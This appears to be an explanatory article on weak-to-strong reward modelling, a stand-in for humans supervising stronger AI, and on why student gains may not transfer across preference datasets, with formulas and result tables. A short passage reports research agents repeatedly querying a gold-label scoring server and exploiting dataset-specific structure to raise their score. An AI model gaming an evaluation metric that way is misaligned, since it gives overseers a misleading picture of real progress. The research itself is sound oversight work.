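# Weak-to-strong reward models on new preference datasets: why gains on the training data may not transfer

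## How does a weak model teach a stronger one to judge responses?

Weak-to-strong reward modelling trains a large language model to judge responses using only judgements from a smaller, less accurate model. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next; with further training, it can score responses instead of writing them. The larger model often becomes more accurate than the smaller one, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. They study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect later, when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

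Most experiments test the larger model on data much like its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested it on preference datasets it was not trained on. They found that a model could beat its teacher by a wide margin on similar data but do no better than the teacher on the new datasets.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for a better response. Developers use this score mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to write responses that score well. Developers also use reward models for reranking, in which the assistant writes several responses and only the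 highest-scoring one is kept. Le and colleagues try this with four candidates at a time. In both uses, the reward model's errors affect the responses users see.

A language model needs only a small change to become a reward model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Normally the model uses the last layer's vectors to predict the next token. Developers replace the part that makes this prediction with a small linear head. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this head produces a single score from the final hidden state. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the standard recipe keeps only the head's output at the last token of the response and discards the rest. The score is therefore a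 weighted sum of the numbers in one vector, so a quality of the response can affect the score only if that vector reflects it.

Developers then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset to adjust its weights for the new task. Le and colleagues do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the narrow dimension they share. The study uses rank 16, at which a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The hidden states still change because the layers compute with the original weights plus the addition.

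The training data contain choices, not scores. What connects the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives the probability that response A beats response B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77, a 77% chance that A is the preferred response. Scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same 77%, because only the gap matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people actually chose. In the example that loss is 0.26 if they chose A and 1.46 if they chose B. To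 test the finished model, researchers count how often the preferred response in a pair gets the higher score. Guessing earns 50%.

### The weak-to-strong procedure

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes the procedure, and later studies mostly follow it. For example, in one experiment by Le and colleagues, the small model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with roughly one billion weights, and the large one is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with roughly eight billion. The source dataset, which supplies the training data, is HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses.

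1. Split the training pairs into two equal halves. For HelpSteer3 that makes 8,854 pairs each.
2. Fine-tune the small model on the first half, using the preference labels that come with the dataset. These are the gold labels, which the experiment treats as correct. The result is the weak teacher.
3. Run the teacher on the second half, with the gold labels put aside. For each pair it gives a probability that the first response is better, and this probability is the soft label. The teacher has never trained on these pairs, so its labels carry the errors it would make on any fresh data of the kind.
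4. Fine-tune the large model on the second half with the soft labels alone. This is the strong student, or the naive student when the researchers add no further method.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. This strong ceiling is only a reference point, an estimate of what the student could have reached with good labels.

The loss in step 4 is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probability and the student's. Write $q$ for the teacher's probability that A beats B and $p$ for the student's. The loss on that pair is

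$$-\,q \log p \;-\; (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and it is smallest when $p = q$. If the teacher puts 0.70 on A, a student that also puts 0.70 on A has a loss of 0.61, while a student at 0.90 has a loss of 0.76. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score gap works out to $p - q$. Training therefore widens the gap where the student is less sure of A than the teacher, and narrows it where the student is more sure. It does so even if A really is the better response and 0.90 was the better judgement. Nothing in the objective refers to the gold label, and a student that reached the minimum on every pair would be a copy of its teacher, mistakes included.

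To see how far a student gets beyond copying, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}$$

In the Llama experiment on HelpSteer3, the teacher gets 74.03% of test pairs right, the naive student 75.74%, and the ceiling 79.34%. The student gains 1.71 points out of a possible 5.31, a PGR of 32%. On the 915 test pairs, the student gets about 16 more right than the teacher, and the ceiling about 49 more. Each accuracy is a mean over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points for the teacher and 0.72 for the student. The student's gain is larger than this variation, though not by a wide margin.

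A PGR of 1 means that the student trained on weak labels did as well as one trained on gold labels. A student that perfectly imitates its teacher scores 0, as explained in an account of the method by EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the language-task experiments with openly available models. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher and above 1 when it beats the ceiling. A small gap between teacher and ceiling exaggerates the ratio in either direction.

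### Why a student can beat its teacher

If the loss pushes the student to imitate the teacher, a PGR above zero needs explaining. Burns and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. A large model that can write good answers should already have hidden states that separate good answers from bad. On this view, the weak labels only indicate which of the model's many existing distinctions the score should follow. The teacher's mistakes are less likely to match one of these distinctions, so they are harder to learn. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this argument, the data favour the teacher's flawed rule because it generated the labels, but the student starts with a higher prior on the true rule.

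Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the intuition holds under certain conditions. In their example, a crude teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". This rule mislabels a review that complains of an incredible waste of money. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce the rule exactly, including its errors. For a student that works from pretrained sentence vectors, the complaint probably lies close to other angry reviews, many of which the rule labels correctly because they contain "horrible". If this student treats neighbouring texts alike, it cannot label the complaint positive without also mislabelling some of those neighbours, so it fits the teacher's labels best overall by labelling the complaint negative.

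The proof applies only when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. If the teacher misjudges one whole kind of response, such as every long and cautious answer, the student has few correct neighbours to generalise from and can easily copy the error.

Experiments mostly support the pretraining account. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Yao and colleagues took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B at successive points in pretraining, and used each as a student on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with teachers of about a billion weights. Roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat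 their teacher. Later ones did, and then accuracy levelled off. They trained only a linear head on frozen hidden states, so the later students' advantage must have come from the hidden states that pretraining gave them. They also report that the best students came from the snapshots whose hidden states best separated the relevant concepts linearly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. Some of that correlation is built in, because the students were themselves linear readouts of the same hidden states.

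The student's advantage can fade as training continues. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simplified image network and finds that, with plentiful data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early on but can get worse with further training. In the mathematical model in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher passes on an easy, specialised skill, while the student brings a harder one from pretraining and can lose it through too much training on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues saw the pattern in real reward models. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against gold labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before one full pass through the data.

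### Standing in for human supervisors

The procedure imitates a case where better labels are not available. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably say whether the code is safe to run, so human preference labels on it would contain errors, much as the small model's labels do now. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak model stands in for humans and the strong one for the systems they would have to oversee. This substitution makes the outcome measurable because gold labels already exist for the tasks used.

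The experiment is also easier than the real problem in two ways, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas nothing in particular has trained today's large models to predict a small model's errors. Imitating the supervisor's errors is therefore a greater danger in the real case. Second, today's models pretrain on human text, which already contains examples of competent human judgement. Abilities beyond the human level would have no such examples and might be harder to bring out. This second concern applies even more to the Llama experiment above, because its student starts from an "Instruct" model, which has already been tuned to follow instructions, while OpenAI's students had only been pretrained.

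Le and colleagues add a requirement that the original setup did not test. The student must still outperform its teacher when the data changes, or the analogy is not worth much. People may be able to give even weak labels for only some kinds of task, while a reward model in use has to score responses for far more kinds.

### Early results on reward models

Burns and colleagues tested three settings in 2023, and reward modelling gave the weakest results. They used models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and tested them on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the private comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the language tasks, the naive student recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% when the student was among the largest. On the ChatGPT data, it usually recovered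 about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when teacher and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues could not explain the difference and listed it as an open question.

Burns and colleagues' best remedy for reward modelling was an extra step of generative fine-tuning before training on the weak labels, whereas for language tasks it was an added loss term that favours confident predictions. In the extra step, they trained the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses in the comparison data, ignoring which response people had preferred. This raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra step. Stopping training at the best moment added around 5 points more, but identifying that moment required gold labels, which Burns and colleagues call cheating. The two together brought PGR to between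 30% and 40%.

Generative fine-tuning improved the student even though the teacher's labels were just as poor as before, which suggests that the gain came from changing the student before it trained on those labels. However, some of the responses used for fine-tuning may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the student a little outside help. The tests also used the same kind of comparison data as the training, so it is unclear whether a student prepared this way would judge other data any better.

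In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion, using chat preferences from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The test data included two benchmarks from outside the source datasets, but the headline PGR pools them with data from the source datasets, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery carried over. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time. This gave them feedback based on gold labels, which a person supervising a more capable system would not have.

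Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original setting, to Claude Sonnet 4 with a different set of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the signal they got from the base model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting preferences from it. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the datasets and models the agents worked with.

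## What changes between one preference dataset and another?

Le and colleagues test transfer with six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They train a model on one dataset, then test it on pairs from the other two in the same category (the target datasets) without further training. For a model trained on HelpSteer3, the targets are UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful. All three are meant to capture which of two responses is more helpful, but different teams built them, using different prompts, responses from different models, and different ways of deciding what counts as "more helpful".

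### The six datasets

Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the oldest of these datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project that produced them, in which Anthropic tried updating its assistant every week with fresh human feedback. According to a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers saw a prompt and two model-written responses, and marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. Anthropic collected the two kinds of data separately. For harmlessness, it asked the workers to "red team" the model, which means writing prompts likely to draw out a harmful response. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the data, counts more than 200 models trained on it.

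For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*) took prompts from logs of real chatbot use and had two different models, out of a pool of 17, respond to each. Three to five annotators compared the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped the pair if those were more than two steps apart, and otherwise averaged them into a label. They also filtered out unsafe prompts and responses, so a model trained on HelpSteer3 should see very few requests it ought to refuse. The full release has 40,476 samples, covering general chat, science, code and languages other than English. Le and colleagues use 18,623 pairs for training and testing, close to the 18,638 samples in the general-chat part, so they may have used only that part.

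GPT-4, rather than people, labelled the UltraFeedback dataset. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected about 64,000 instructions from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses to an instruction at once, to keep its scoring consistent. The preferred response in a pair is the one with the better scores.

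AI models wrote most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had one model write 63.6% of the prompts and another write 14.0%, aiming to cover 19 categories of harm at three levels of severity. Small Llama models wrote the responses. People and an AI system annotated the response pairs jointly, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Le and colleagues use the dataset for harmlessness, so the preferred response in each pair is the safer one.

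RAIL is the least documented dataset. Le and colleagues say its labels are based on several responsible-AI criteria, and cite *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025). That paper sets out eight dimensions (fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact) and uses them to score the values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations. It contains no pairs of responses, so it does not establish who or what labelled RAIL's pairs, or how the dimensions combine into one preference.

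The table gives Le and colleagues' statistics for the data they used. Lengths are averages in tokens, and the last column is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer.

| Dataset | Who judged the pairs | Training pairs | Test pairs | Prompt length | Preferred response length | Preferred is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Crowdworkers | 115,396 | 2,332 | 162 | 56 | 59% |
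| HelpSteer3 | Three to five annotators per pair | 17,708 | 915 | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 53,748 | 1,728 | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Crowdworkers | 42,254 | 2,298 | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI jointly | 26,874 | 1,222 | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Unclear | 7,862 | 973 | 137 | 47 | 34% |

The labels also differ in how predictable they are. Le and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on gold labels and tested each model on the same dataset it was trained on. The models got between 71% and 73% of pairs right on the two Anthropic datasets, and between 77% and 92% on the other four. The lower accuracy on Anthropic's data fits a complaint by Wang and colleagues, who were presenting a competing dataset, that Anthropic's labels are low quality because the crowdworkers had few quality checks. Pairs of very similar responses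 would also lower accuracy.

### Prompts, responses and labels change together

Preference datasets differ in their prompts, their responses and the rule for labelling the responses. Any one of these differences could lower a reward model's accuracy on a new dataset.

The prompts differ in origin and length as well as topic. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their prompts while trying to provoke a particular assistant. A model following written safety guidelines produced most of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, which are less than half as long as Anthropic's. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens because many include several earlier turns of conversation, so the reward model has to relate the response to much more context than in Anthropic Helpful.

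The responses differ even more. A preferred response in HelpSteer3 is about seven times as long as one in Anthropic Helpful. The models that generated HelpSteer3's responses include Gemma, Mistral and Phi models from 2024, whereas UltraFeedback's include GPT-4, Bard, Vicuna and the much weaker Pythia-12B. The two datasets share no models. A reward model that has learned to tell a strong Mistral response from a weak Gemma one may rely on differences that are absent from UltraFeedback or that relate to preference differently there.

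The labelling rule can change even when the prompts and responses look alike. Even within HelpSteer3, ratings from one contractor's annotators, who covered general chat, science and code, cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while ratings from a second contractor's annotators, who covered other languages, cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first contractor trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

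Le and colleagues acknowledge that all of this shifts at once in their experiments, and that they cannot say how much each change contributes. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, designed a test that separates some of it. They took their gold labels from another reward model, which stood in for human judgement, so the labelling rule never changed. They then tested reward models on four kinds of data:

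- the training prompts, with new responses from the same models that wrote the training responses;
- new prompts, with responses from those same models;
- the training prompts, with responses from models not used in training;
- new prompts, with responses from models not used in training.

Hong and colleagues trace poor generalisation in this setting to the training objective. The Bradley–Terry loss favours ever larger gaps between scores, and they find that training on it makes the size of the final hidden states vary too much between responses. An unusually large final vector can give a response an extreme score. To discourage extreme scores, they add a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. This improved on the plain loss in all four tests, and with eight-billion-weight models it also added more than 5% on difficult preference judgements. An assistant trained against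 the improved reward model wrote responses 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of assistants, rose by 7%.

A reward model can generalise poorly to new prompts and new writers even if the labelling rule stays the same. A change to training can recover some of the lost performance in that case, but we can't expect it to do so when the rule itself changes.

### When two labelling rules conflict

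Suppose someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. Response A declines and suggests calling a locksmith. Response B explains how to do it with a paper clip and adds that this is only for a cabinet you own. In one dataset, annotators prefer whichever response could do less harm, so the gold label is A. In another, they rate safety, transparency, reliability and usefulness, and average the scores. B scores slightly lower than A on safety but higher on the rest, so the gold label is B. The first rule resembles the one for PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL's dimensions suggest a rule like the second.

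A reward model gives each response one score, and nothing in the prompt or the responses indicates which rule applies. The model is therefore wrong on the second dataset if it scores A higher, and on the first if it scores B higher. Better hidden states do not help, because even if they recorded the risk and usefulness of both responses perfectly, the linear head would still have to weigh risk against usefulness the same way on both datasets.

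The cost of such conflicts depends on how common they are. Imagine labelling the same set of pairs under both rules, and let $d$ be the share on which the labels differ. On each of those pairs the model can be right under only one rule, so its accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ under the two rules must satisfy

$$a_1 + a_2 \le 2 - d$$

If the rules differ on 20% of pairs, a model that follows the first rule perfectly scores 80% under the second. Conflicts also shrink gains. If the model's errors fall evenly on the pairs where the rules agree and the pairs where they differ, then

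$$a_2 = a_1(1-d) + (1-a_1)\,d = d + (1-2d)\,a_1$$

With $d$ at 20%, a student that beats its teacher by 10 points under the source rule beats it by 6 under the target rule, if the gain is equal on disputed and undisputed pairs. The gain shrinks only because the rules differ. If the extra accuracy comes mainly from the disputed pairs, because the student has learned what is specific to the source rule, the student can even score below its teacher under the target rule.

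Real datasets contain different pairs, so a model trained on two of them could learn to recognise each dataset's style and apply the rule that goes with it. If the model is trained on only one, its training data contain no evidence that another rule exists.

Le and colleagues do not measure $d$ for their datasets, which would require labelling the same pairs under two rules, but some evidence suggests it is above zero. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. GPT-4 wrote some of the responses in UltraFeedback, so some of that dataset's labels probably reflect this bias, which HelpSteer3's human annotators had no particular reason to share.

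Ji and colleagues have evidence that combining two criteria into one label gives worse results on both. They fine-tuned three assistants with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and again with a single label that traded one off against the other. All three were more helpful and more harmless when trained with separate labels. For the newest assistant, the win rate over the original version was 87.8% with separate labels and 82.5% with the single label for helpfulness, and 92.5% and 86.8% for harmlessness. The training algorithm changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

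### Shortcuts learned from gold labels

A reward model can also fail on a new dataset because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the reason for it. Wang and colleagues describe a shortcut in RewardBench, a popular test for reward models. In its mathematics questions, the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box, and the rejected ones put it after a heading. A model could pick the right solution from the formatting alone.

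Results from Cui and colleagues suggest that much of what a reward model learns is specific to its dataset, even when the labels are good. They trained one 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labelled datasets. They tested both on those three datasets and on a fourth human-labelled one, WebGPT, which neither model had trained on. On the three datasets that supplied the extra training data, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 71.0% (Anthropic Helpful), from 66.8% to 74.0% (a summarisation dataset) and from 68.4% to 73.7% (a dataset drawn from online forums). On WebGPT, it rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that UltraFeedback already transfers well, but it also means that what the model learned from the three extra datasets barely helped it on a fourth.

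Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for the shortcuts directly. They used two collections of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 different models. The other, Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs in the English part they used, and one model wrote all of its responses. They trained a one-billion-weight Llama model 25 times on each collection, leaving out a different subset of users each time, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from 5. This let them measure how far a correct judgement depends on having seen the pair:

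$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the human's choice. If $p$ averages 0.95 in the runs that included a pair and 0.55 in the runs that did not, memorisation is 0.40. A high value means the model could not get the pair right from what it had learned elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues then described each pair with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether a response refuses the request, along with the information that came with the datasets. They fitted a small network to find which features predicted memorisation.

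In PRISM, which model wrote each response mattered most. The reward models never received this information, so they must have picked it up from style. They favoured responses from the models that people in the dataset tended to prefer. When a person preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models did much worse on that pair if they had not trained on it. Preferring responses from a generally good model is a sensible guess within PRISM, but it is of little use in a dataset whose responses come from different models. HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback have no response models in common.

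Community Alignment has only one writer, so the reward models could not use this cue there. They struggled with unseen pairs from users whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics. Almost all of the group had joined in a second round of recruitment, which set them apart from other users. The reward models seem to have memorised something about how this group wrote prompts and chose responses, which has little to do with human preference in general.

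The reward models also tended to give higher scores to longer, more complex responses and to responses that complied with the request. They had to memorise the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response or a refusal. Both tendencies could matter for the harmlessness datasets, where the preferred response is usually the shorter one and is probably often a refusal.

Length is the easiest of these cues to check against Le and colleagues' statistics. Ignoring ties, always picking the longer response would score 59% on Anthropic Helpful and 56% on each of the other two helpfulness datasets. Always picking the shorter one would score 57%, 62% and 66% on Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. The favored length is therefore the same for all three datasets within a category but differs between the categories. Since Le and colleagues only test transfer within a category, a simple length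 shortcut should carry over and help a little, so it cannot be the whole explanation for poor transfer. Their naive Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 gets 54.42% of Anthropic Helpful's test pairs right, which is probably worse than always choosing the longer response.

Verhoeven and colleagues' findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. Their features explain between a third and two fifths of the variation in memorisation. A smaller set of runs with a three-billion-weight model gave similar results, but larger models remain untested. Accuracy on held-out data was best after one pass through the training pairs, but they deliberately overtrained for three passes to study memorisation. Their models are therefore a worse guide to a carefully tuned reward model, but perhaps a fair guide to those of Le and colleagues, who also train for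 three passes and evaluate the final version. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test a model trained on one collection on the other, so the damage to transfer is their prediction.

How a reward model computes its score also affects how much it relies on surface cues. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares reward models that have a separate linear head with ones that derive the score from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of a response. With the same data, loss and starting model, the second kind relies more on superficial features of the wording and often does worse when the wording changes. Le and colleagues use a linear head, so their models avoid this weakness. But their weak teachers train on gold labels from a single dataset, and any shortcut a teacher learns there can reach the student through the teacher's soft labels.

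## Do in-distribution gains carry over, and are weak labels to blame when they do not?

A naive student usually still outperforms its teacher when the dataset changes. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the average lead is 1.2 points on the source dataset and 2.4 points on the target datasets, so the gains carry over better than the study's title implies. The same students score about 6.4 points lower on a target dataset than a model trained on that dataset. Weak labels explain only a small part of this shortfall, since roughly four fifths of it would remain if the students had trained on gold labels. Results on individual datasets differ widely from these averages.

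### Two model pairs and six datasets

Le and colleagues run the weak-to-strong procedure with two pairs of models: the Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B teaching Qwen3-8B. They run each pair on each of the six preference datasets, which makes 12 source settings. Each source setting has two target datasets, for a total of 24 source–target pairs. They train with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy.

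No target data is used to train the teacher, produce its labels or train the student. The learning rate (0.0002) and other settings are the same throughout, but the student trains on 57,698 pairs when the source is Anthropic Helpful and only 3,931 when it is RAIL.

Some of these datasets are much harder than others, which makes accuracy on a single source hard to compare with accuracy on a single target. The average source and target accuracies are comparable, though, because every dataset is the source once and a target twice for each pair of models, so both averages cover the same test sets in the same proportions.

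### Source gain, target gain and net transfer score

Write $A_w(S,E)$ for the accuracy on dataset $E$ of a teacher trained on source $S$, and $A_m(S,E)$ for the accuracy of its student. Le and colleagues measure the student's lead on the source $S$ and on a target $T$:

$$\text{source gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{target gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) defines the source gain in terms of loss. It proves that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the student's "misfit", which is its error measured against the teacher's labels. The theorem does not guarantee higher accuracy, because a model can lower its loss without ranking more pairs correctly.

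A student could do well on a target and still have become worse than its teacher on the source. The net transfer score (NTS) subtracts any such loss:

$$\text{NTS} = \text{target gain} - \max(0,\; -\,\text{source gain})$$

For example, the naive Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback is 0.41 points below its teacher on UltraFeedback and 3.61 points above it on HelpSteer3, so its NTS is 3.20. If the student at least matches its teacher on the source, NTS equals the target gain. The two differ most for methods that lose a lot of source accuracy. For naive students the difference is small, with an average target gain of 2.4 and an average NTS of 2.1.

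### Why performance gap recovered fails when the gap is small

Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the student's gain by the distance between teacher and ceiling. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher gets 87.97% of test pairs right and the ceiling 88.05%. The distance is 0.08 points, or about one pair out of 1,222. The naive student scores 88.79%, a gain of 0.82 points, so its PGR is

$$\frac{88.79 - 87.97}{88.05 - 87.97} = \frac{0.82}{0.08} = 10.25$$

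or 1,025%. On the same dataset the naive Llama student gains 4.91 points, six times as much, but its PGR is only 146% because its ceiling is 3.36 points above its teacher.

The sign of the PGR is no more reliable than its size. Accuracy varies between seeds by 0.48 points for the Qwen teacher and 0.42 for the ceiling, so the ceiling scored higher than the teacher largely by luck. If the ceiling had got two fewer pairs right, the PGR for the same student and teacher would have been about −1,025%.

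*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid whenever the teacher beats the ceiling, and leaves those results blank. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, its Mistral-7B teacher scored 89.4% and its Llama3-8B ceiling 89.1%. The problem also arises on target datasets. When Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 are evaluated on the Anthropic Helpful test, the teacher scores 59.43%, the student 59.39% and the ceiling 58.40%. The student scores below its teacher, but its PGR is positive (4%) because the ceiling is also below the teacher. When Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF are evaluated on the RAIL test, the teacher and ceiling both score 81.50%, so calculating PGR would require dividing by zero.

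One remedy is to choose models whose performance is far apart, as Wen and colleagues did when they picked their Qwen models partly for the large gap. Another is to add up the gains before dividing. Over the 12 source settings, the naive students gain 14.4 points in total and the ceilings gain 26.5, so the students recover 54% of the gain from gold labels. Over the 24 source–target pairs, the totals are 58.4 and 86.1, so they recover 68%. By this measure, the students do slightly better on new datasets than on the ones they were trained on.

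### Results for the naive student

The first table gives accuracy on the source dataset, in percent.

| Models | Source dataset | Teacher | Naive student | Ceiling | Source gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 79.34 | 1.71 | 32% |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.60 | 72.64 | 3.13 | 99% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94 | 76.68 | 77.31 | 1.74 | 73% |
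| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | 70.02 | 73.11 | 72.54 | 3.09 | 123% |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92 | 90.83 | 89.28 | 4.91 | 146% |
| Llama | RAIL | 89.21 | 90.24 | 91.06 | 1.03 | 56% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −3.06 | −88% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 0.45 | 173% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −0.41 | −89% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | 71.80 | 73.28 | 72.72 | 1.48 | 161% |
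| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 | 0.82 | 1,025% |
| Qwen | RAIL | 89.31 | 88.80 | 91.98 | −0.51 | −19% |

On the source data, every Llama student beats its teacher, but three of the six Qwen students do not, and the average Qwen gain is −0.2 points. Qwen students have less room to improve, since their ceilings average only 1.3 points above their teachers, compared with 3.1 for Llama. The "ceiling" is not a true upper limit, as students beat it in five of the 12 settings.

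The second table gives accuracy on the target datasets, again in percent.

| Source → target | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama gain | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 54.42 | 1.46 | 59.43 | 59.39 | −0.04 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 63.89 | 68.69 | 4.80 | 67.42 | 67.59 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 64.26 | 68.85 | 4.59 | 61.64 | 67.21 | 5.57 |
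| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 65.51 | 70.49 | 4.98 | 68.58 | 73.73 | 5.15 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 64.48 | 70.27 | 5.79 | 67.21 | 70.82 | 3.61 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 62.14 | 62.74 | 0.60 | 62.09 | 63.46 | 1.37 |
| Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.75 | 92.72 | 1.97 | 87.97 | 90.02 | 2.05 |
| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 88.49 | 88.49 | 0.00 | 82.73 | 83.25 | 0.52 |
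| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 61.58 | 64.23 | 2.65 | 63.58 | 64.93 | 1.35 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 76.98 | 79.24 | 2.26 | 81.50 | 83.35 | 1.85 |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 68.62 | 71.06 | 2.44 | 67.75 | 69.28 | 1.53 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.62 | 95.66 | 2.04 | 91.24 | 92.96 | 1.72 |

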